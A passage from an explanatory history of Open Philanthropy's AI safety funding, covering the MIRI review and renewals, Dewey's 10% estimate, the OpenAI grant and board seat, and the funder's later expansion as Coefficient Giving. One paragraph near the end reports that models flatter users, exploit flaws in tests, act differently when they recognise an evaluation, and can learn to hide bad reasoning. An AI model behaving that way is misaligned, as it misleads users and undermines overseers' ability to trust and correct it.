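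Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideal theories of reasoning could not run on any computer, so even an extremely slow method was progress. He agreed that the reinforcement learning research was worthwhile, but he expected other people to do it anyway.

One paper did impress its outside reviewer. In it, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked on getting proof-checking software to reason about its own proofs. Gödel's theorems imply that a consistent logical system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so a program cannot simply certify an upgraded version of itself that relies on the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar instead used a series of levels, in which a program at level *n* can certify a successor at level *n* − 1. Adding levels requires stronger mathematical assumptions. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world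 had the background to begin such a project. The two advisors who read the paper disagreed about its value for safety. One thought it about as promising as other safety research. The other called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but expected future AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb, which would make the problem irrelevant.

Soares had predicted much of this before the reviews began. He gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would rate "Inductive Coherence" as "meh", with 20% each for good and bad. He expected most reviewers to accept the mathematics without seeing why the problem mattered. He gave the Fallenstein and Kumar paper only a 10% chance of a good review.

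MIRI also warned that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they spent far more time discussing the work with its staff. If so, the outside reviews could not distinguish a good research program from a bad one. This objection applies less to Dewey and the advisors, who had talked with MIRI at length and were mostly still unconvinced. But Christiano, who had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

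### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more researchers, but recommended $500,000 for one year. It said it could see a case for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and that it chose the figure that best signaled its attitude. It expected to give similar amounts to strong academic grantees, though it did not think MIRI's research alone was as valuable as theirs.

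The main argument for giving MIRI any money was that the review might be wrong. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and if it was better than it looked, hardly anyone else would fund it. Open Philanthropy also wanted some researchers in the field to be unusually pessimistic, since they might notice problems that others missed. MIRI had written in depth about how hard it is to give AI the right values as early as 2001, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they spent on the review.

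Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had led some mainstream researchers to dismiss the whole subject or avoid it for fear of being associated with MIRI. Even so, it expected to renew the grant after a year. After two years, it would probably want a stronger case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

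### Dewey's 10% estimate

Dewey published his own assessment of highly reliable agent design in 2017. He had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a clear statement of why the research was necessary. He and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions of the case, but they found none of them persuasive and doubted that they captured MIRI's views. He therefore used a simpler one:

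1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will be unable to correct many of the possible systems once they are capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers should therefore understand reasoning and decision-making deeply before they build such a system.

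Soares thought this was a decent summary but changed the third step. He expected any large program to contain plenty of harmless flaws, and worried instead about early design choices that look small but later make a system extremely hard to align. His example was the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a decision from the early 1970s that was still causing security holes decades later. He also thought a careful team was most likely to fail without causing a catastrophe, either because it could not build advanced AI or because it could see that its system was misaligned but could not fix it.

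The case for the research still caused some confusion years later. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found four arguments in use. The most modest was that the research teaches people something useful about AI safety. Another was that it would make researchers less confused about what an agent is, and that alignment is hopeless without this. Some supporters hoped for a theory precise enough to build a safe system from scratch. The most ambitious hope was for a theory that could predict the behavior of any AI system, even one that its designers did not understand.

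Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to real systems. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone design or repair a working AI system. The best-known example, AIXI, describes an ideal agent that no computer can run. It had inspired a couple of accomplished researchers but, as far as Dewey knew, had not solved any practical problem. Soares had in mind a theory more like Bayesian probability, which researchers use to justify and improve machine learning methods without building a perfect Bayesian reasoner. He hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way.

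Dewey was also troubled that so few AI researchers supported the work. Some who cared about alignment and liked other ideas of MIRI's still did not support it. He considered whether the reason might only be MIRI's unusual style and distance from universities. He thought that was probably why philosophers had neglected MIRI's work on decision theory, which he believed was good. But he knew of philosophers who had studied that work seriously and admired it, and he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers. Given these doubts, he estimated a 20% chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI if they had done relatively little other alignment research.

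He lowered this to 10% because he thought another approach, which he called "learning to reason from humans", was more promising. He drew heavily on Christiano's writing. Developers usually train a system to get good results and let it find its own way of reaching them. Under this approach, they would train the reasoning itself, using examples from people and people's judgments of each step. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. It would also consult people more in unfamiliar situations or when it might cause serious harm.

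Christiano argued that such a system would not need a perfect understanding of human values, since even a vague understanding is enough to see that the user does not want to die. A system that was roughly right would ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, so they could correct its remaining mistakes. He also had a plan for going beyond human ability. A person could spend an hour on a task and train an AI system to do it in milliseconds. That system could then spend an hour on a harder task and train its own successor, and so on, with each generation reasoning in ways that people would endorse if they knew more and thought faster.

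Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had been trying to find difficulties in Christiano's ideas, thought those ideas might look better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticized them. Christiano seemed to be the only person working on his approach, and others who had looked into it had not written down their objections. Dai also asked what would happen if an overseer forbade a dangerous technique and a competitor used it anyway. Christiano replied that his proposals were easier to criticize because they were more concrete, and that MIRI's approach would run into many of the same problems. He gave his own approach roughly even odds of working, but thought MIRI considered it obviously unworkable. Dai's worry about scrutiny seems right to me, and it applied particularly to Open Philanthropy because Christiano had a rival approach and was one of the advisors who had reviewed MIRI.

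Dewey thought a 10% chance was still enough to want some of this research to continue. Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, and MIRI could use money immediately, whereas most other safety grants took a lot of his staff's time. But MIRI's research attracted few AI researchers, so it was less useful for field building, his main aim. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep gathering evidence on whether its approach worked, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

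### The renewals

Open Philanthropy nevertheless increased its support in October 2017, in a renewal led by Beckstead. It recommended $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, this was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for making a large grant to MIRI. It had made more AI grants since 2016, so the grant would no longer look like such a strong endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction, the result that had been too secret to show outside reviewers in 2016. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone of that standing so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical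 work.

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 20% means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 20 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues required, roughly, that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy and risking a limited amount of money could make unlimited profits. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing shares at 20 cents for claims that some late digit of π is a 7. If about one claim in ten is true, a trader who sold these shares would gain an average of 10 cents on each one, indefinitely. The requirement rules this out, so the price has to settle near 10 cents unless the reasoner finds a faster way to predict the digits.

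Garrabrant and colleagues proved that many other features of good reasoning follow from the same requirement, and gave an algorithm that satisfies it. The reasoner can form accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without running into the usual paradoxes. But they called the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses resources inefficiently and offers only weak guarantees about how soon its answers become good.

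The new review was good evidence that MIRI could do first-rate technical work, which the 2016 reviewers had doubted. It was weaker evidence that the work would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy remained skeptical that it would, but now thought there was a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Dewey had already believed something close to this when he was ambivalent about helping MIRI grow. Much of the increase therefore depended on one anonymous reviewer's opinion.

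Open Philanthropy published even less reasoning about the next two grants. In 2019 it recommended $2,652,500 over two years, on top of its existing support. It said that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that its Committee for Effective Altruism Support had set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2020)* (2020) gives the same explanation for a grant of $7,703,750 in April 2020. This was the largest of the four grants, which totaled about $14.6 million.

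### How the disagreement has turned out

By the time of the 2020 grant, MIRI had changed its main research program. In 2017 it had begun looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align and not rely on gradient descent, the gradual adjustment by which neural networks learn. It kept most of this work private. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had done the work badly.

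This was a bad result for Open Philanthropy, which had supplied roughly two-thirds of the money MIRI reported receiving that year. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had asked for a case that was easier to evaluate, and it then increased its funding while MIRI made its main research harder to evaluate. But the research Open Philanthropy had reviewed was separate from the project that failed. MIRI continued some of its older theoretical work on a smaller scale, including new mathematical models of agents and of reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong.

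Dewey's doubts about that older work look well founded so far. He thought it especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI resembled the systems of 2017. The leading systems of 2026 are far larger and more capable, but they are still neural networks that learn by gradient descent. Nobody is known to have used logical induction to design one or make it safer. A theory for building safe systems from scratch is little help when companies build them another way. Nobody has developed the most ambitious theory that Rice and Manheim described, which would still be useful because it would apply to any system.

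The approach Dewey preferred has done much better, at least in part. Christiano helped develop the method of training systems on people's ratings of their behavior, and OpenAI used it to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which follows instructions. Other companies adopted similar methods. Language models also learn a great deal of human reasoning from text, and they usually understand what people want well enough to support Christiano's point that a rough understanding is not hard to achieve.

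Dewey's approach remains unproven, though. He wanted people to judge models' reasoning, but developers mostly reward models for their answers, and increasingly for passing automatic tests. Models still flatter their users, exploit flaws in the tests they train on and sometimes behave differently when they recognize an evaluation. Penalizing bad reasoning can train a model to hide it. Christiano's plan for a chain of increasingly capable and trustworthy successors is also unproven, although companies now use AI systems to help train and grade other systems.

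Dewey expected some informative failures to appear before AI became too powerful to correct, and they have. Most researchers have responded by trying better training, closer monitoring and ways to see what is going on inside the models, and few have gone back to MIRI's theories. MIRI could still be right that these methods will fail with much more capable systems, but that would not show that its own research could have solved the problem in time.

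MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had gone far too slowly, and that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend work on the most advanced AI. The institute still supports some alignment research, but it now aims mainly to persuade policymakers and the public.

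## The OpenAI grant of 2017 and the program after 2019

In March 2017, between its first two grants to MIRI, Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others had founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, and it worked mostly on making AI more capable. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work, and a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky.

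### What Open Philanthropy wanted from OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the money itself to do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky and one other board member were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. He also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups working on AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

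Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to at least one organization that was trying to build transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. Its technical advisors thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit this description best. Such laboratories would affect whether safety researchers had good places to work and whether other scientists took them seriously. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organization that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred to be in a position to respond to events rather than bet on any one line of research.

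OpenAI received $10 million a year. MIRI received $1.25 million a year after its 2017 renewal, the Center for Human-Compatible AI about $1.1 million, and Mila $0.6 million, so OpenAI got more than three times as much as the other three combined. Open Philanthropy said it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain its full thinking about the size of the grant, but that it was less worried about becoming too large a funder because OpenAI had other significant sources of money.

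The two organizations had disagreed about openness. At its launch, OpenAI emphasized distributing AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, but also thought it might increase them if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 OpenAI had published statements closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

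When a questioner at his 2017 talk called the grant a big bet on openness, Dewey said he didn't think it was "a strong vote in favor of openness". He understood OpenAI to treat openness as a good starting point and expected it to hold back anything whose release would be disastrous. He thought people had reason to favor openness if they feared that a small group would gain too much power, and secrecy if they feared that a single hostile actor could do immense harm. OpenAI showed the flexibility he expected in 2019, when it at first withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse.

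### The criticisms

Open Philanthropy disclosed unusually close ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both advised the funder, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The grant would normally have needed Karnofsky's approval. Open Philanthropy presented its informal relationships with OpenAI's staff as partly an advantage, because they would make communication easier. The disclosure let readers take these ties into account, but it did not include a judgment of the grant from anyone without them.

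Critics also compared the grant with the review of MIRI, in which all four advisors came from machine learning, the field most likely to be skeptical of MIRI. Open Philanthropy published no comparable outside assessment of OpenAI, and two of the advisors from the MIRI review worked there by then. Open Philanthropy said it had talked with other AI laboratories and with organizations focused on AI safety, but did not disclose what they had said. Its advisors were right that OpenAI would become important, but they were less well placed to judge whether a safety funder should support it.

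Benjamin Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) made a different objection. It responded to people who had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. If the money mattered so little to OpenAI, Hoffman argued, it must be getting something else, most obviously an endorsement. Donors who wanted to make AI safer would conclude from the grant that OpenAI was a good place for their money. They might even see a consensus, since Open Philanthropy also funded the other safety organizations. If the money did matter, Hoffman thought the grant was worse, because it would expand an organization that he believed was increasing the risk from AI. His post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI also drew attention and resources away from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

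Hoffman's commenters pointed out that OpenAI might not have received the money it had been pledged. They also doubted that it needed an endorsement, since it had famous founders and could already hire the people it wanted. OpenAI's spending supports the first point. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of roughly $32 million. A grant of $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that. A grant that large makes the deal easier to explain without the endorsement, but it makes the worry about expanding OpenAI more serious.

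That worry became the main criticism after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and other companies hurried to compete. Karnofsky later agreed that faster progress in AI was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought it highly debatable whether OpenAI had done more harm than good, and guessed that a company doing similar work in its place would have cared less about the risks. He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from OpenAI as a whole, since much of the grant's purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions.

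Defenders of the grant add that OpenAI already existed and had other backers. Without Open Philanthropy's money, it would probably have looked for investors sooner or asked its original donors for more. But AI research is unpredictable, and a laboratory with more money can make more attempts at a result impressive enough to attract investors. If every $1 million paid for an experiment with a 1% chance of such a result, thirty experiments would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one. The grant's effect would be much smaller if someone else would have paid for the same experiments, and nobody can say with confidence how much of the money OpenAI would have found elsewhere.

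### How the partnership turned out

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly after three years. It wanted to know whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and how far it agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the risks. It does not appear to have published any of these reviews, and it did not renew the grant.

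Outsiders know least about what the partnership changed. Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. People close to Open Philanthropy have said that this led to improvements, but that confidentiality agreements prevent them from saying what those were. OpenAI produced influential alignment research during these years, including Christiano's work on learning from people's ratings. But Christiano and Amodei already worked there when Open Philanthropy made the grant, and they might have done the same research without a sympathetic board member. In 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could raise money from investors but limited their profits. Karnofsky was on the board at the time, but his part in that decision is not publicly known.

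OpenAI is still a leading AI developer in 2026, and ChatGPT made it the best-known AI company in the world. The part of Open Philanthropy's reasoning that held up best was its 2017 statement that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important, made when OpenAI's commercial success was far from obvious.

The people closest to the grant did not stay in agreement about the risks. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and announced a rival company, Anthropic, in 2021. According to press reporting quoted by Willison in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, they had asked the board to remove Altman before they left, and failed. Karnofsky was still on the board then, but his view of the request is not known. The journalist Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Anthropic came to present itself as the principled company that put safety first, in contrast to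 a reckless OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy's right to a board seat lapsed when the three years ended, but Karnofsky stayed on. Loeber notes in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that OpenAI's tax filing for 2020 still lists him as a director. He resigned in the fall of 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. The exact date is unknown. OpenAI (2021) had announced on September 8 that Helen Toner, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, was joining the board. She appears to have been Karnofsky's intended successor, but she did not represent the funder.

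In November 2023 Toner and three other directors fired Altman. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat. Some people who thought the original bargain was reasonable consider losing influence over the board a bigger mistake than making the grant. Keeping a formal right to a seat might have helped, but Altman's return suggests that even a board majority had less power over OpenAI than its legal documents implied.

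The advisors later worked for both companies and the government. Amodei and Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic, and Amodei became its chief executive. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit to which Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million over two years in November 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center*. He later evaluated advanced AI models for the US government. In 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee, according to the foundation's announcement. One of Open Philanthropy's original advisors therefore has a formal role in overseeing OpenAI's safety again, though the role is not tied to a grant this time.

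### A program with too few grantmakers

Daniel Dewey had left Open Philanthropy by May 2021, when it gave him $175,000 to work independently. He planned to summarize existing alignment research and look for promising projects, so that junior researchers could see how to contribute. According to Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead investigated this grant, so he was still working there. By early 2022 Beckstead was running the Future Fund, a new charitable fund paid for by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy gave Dewey another $175,000 in 2022, for a website explaining the global risk from AI and for proposals for safety experiments.

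The program had depended on a few people, and the departures left it with even fewer. Ajeya Cotra began making technical grants in November 2022, and it is unclear whether anyone had worked on them full-time since Dewey left. That same month FTX collapsed, and the Future Fund stopped paying grants. Cotra spent her first few months entirely on applicants who had lost that money, many of them university researchers. After that she mostly renewed existing grants and considered proposals that Open Philanthropy's advisors sent her.

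Nearly a year after she started, Cotra was still the only person at Open Philanthropy whose main job was funding technical research. Luke Muehlhauser's team worked on AI governance, and Claire Zabel's team mostly helped people enter the field, though it sometimes paid for technical training. Cotra held off on an open call for technical proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications. She was also more cautious about funding new organizations, especially those with young founders, because they often ran into complications that university grants avoided. Senior staff had not had enough time to work out a policy on funding them, so she had to think each case through from the beginning.

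Staff time limited technical grantmaking more than money did. Open Philanthropy had already given more than $300 million for work on AI risk, and it could still make large technical grants, such as $10.7 million over 18 months to Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment laboratory it had first funded in 2021. But one person could investigate only so many proposals, and small or unfamiliar applicants probably suffered most. Peter Favaloro, who also made technical grants there, later agreed that a shortage of staff had limited this work too much "over the past year or two". He had begun to build a second team and was preparing an open call.

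### The funder's account in 2025 and its present size

The open call eventually offered $40 million. In 2025 two of the organization's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, recalled in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there had been few obvious ways to improve the outcome of transformative AI in the early years. They were unsure, for example, whether tighter regulation would reduce the risks or move AI development to countries with lower standards. Open Philanthropy therefore funded academic research, policy institutions and the training of new specialists. It gave grantees a lot of freedom and often funded people who disagreed with one another, which Berger and Oehlsen called "a feature of our approach, not a bug".

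This fits the grants to professors, students and MIRI quite well. But Berger and Oehlsen do not discuss the OpenAI grant, which accounted for about three-quarters of the AI money in 2017 and was meant instead to gain influence over a single developer. The 2016 forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 had "felt very bold at the time", they wrote, whereas in 2025 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put artificial general intelligence in June 2033.

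The program has since grown much larger. The organization's total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, and it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and committed $352 million in August alone. The technical safety team made over $150 million of grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving*, a MATS advertisement for a junior grantmaker fellowship on the team.

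Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is now $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well the organization hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving has also committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research.

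Coefficient Giving makes grant decisions much faster than Open Philanthropy did. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, instead of from both Tuna and Karnofsky. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It is also much keener on new organizations than it was when Cotra worked alone, and sometimes looks for a founder when it thinks an organization should exist.

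This takes a lot of staff time, which Coefficient Giving still describes as its main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, estimates that a new employee would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. It had also closed a request for proposals so that staff could spend more time finding founders.

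The shortage puzzled one reader, because another funder hires people for a month or two and distributes millions of dollars on their advice. The reply was that the new employees would spend most of their time on planning and on creating organizations, which takes far longer than choosing among applications. Another commenter thought the OpenAI grant looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and wanted Coefficient Giving, before hiring more grantmakers, to examine publicly what had gone wrong.
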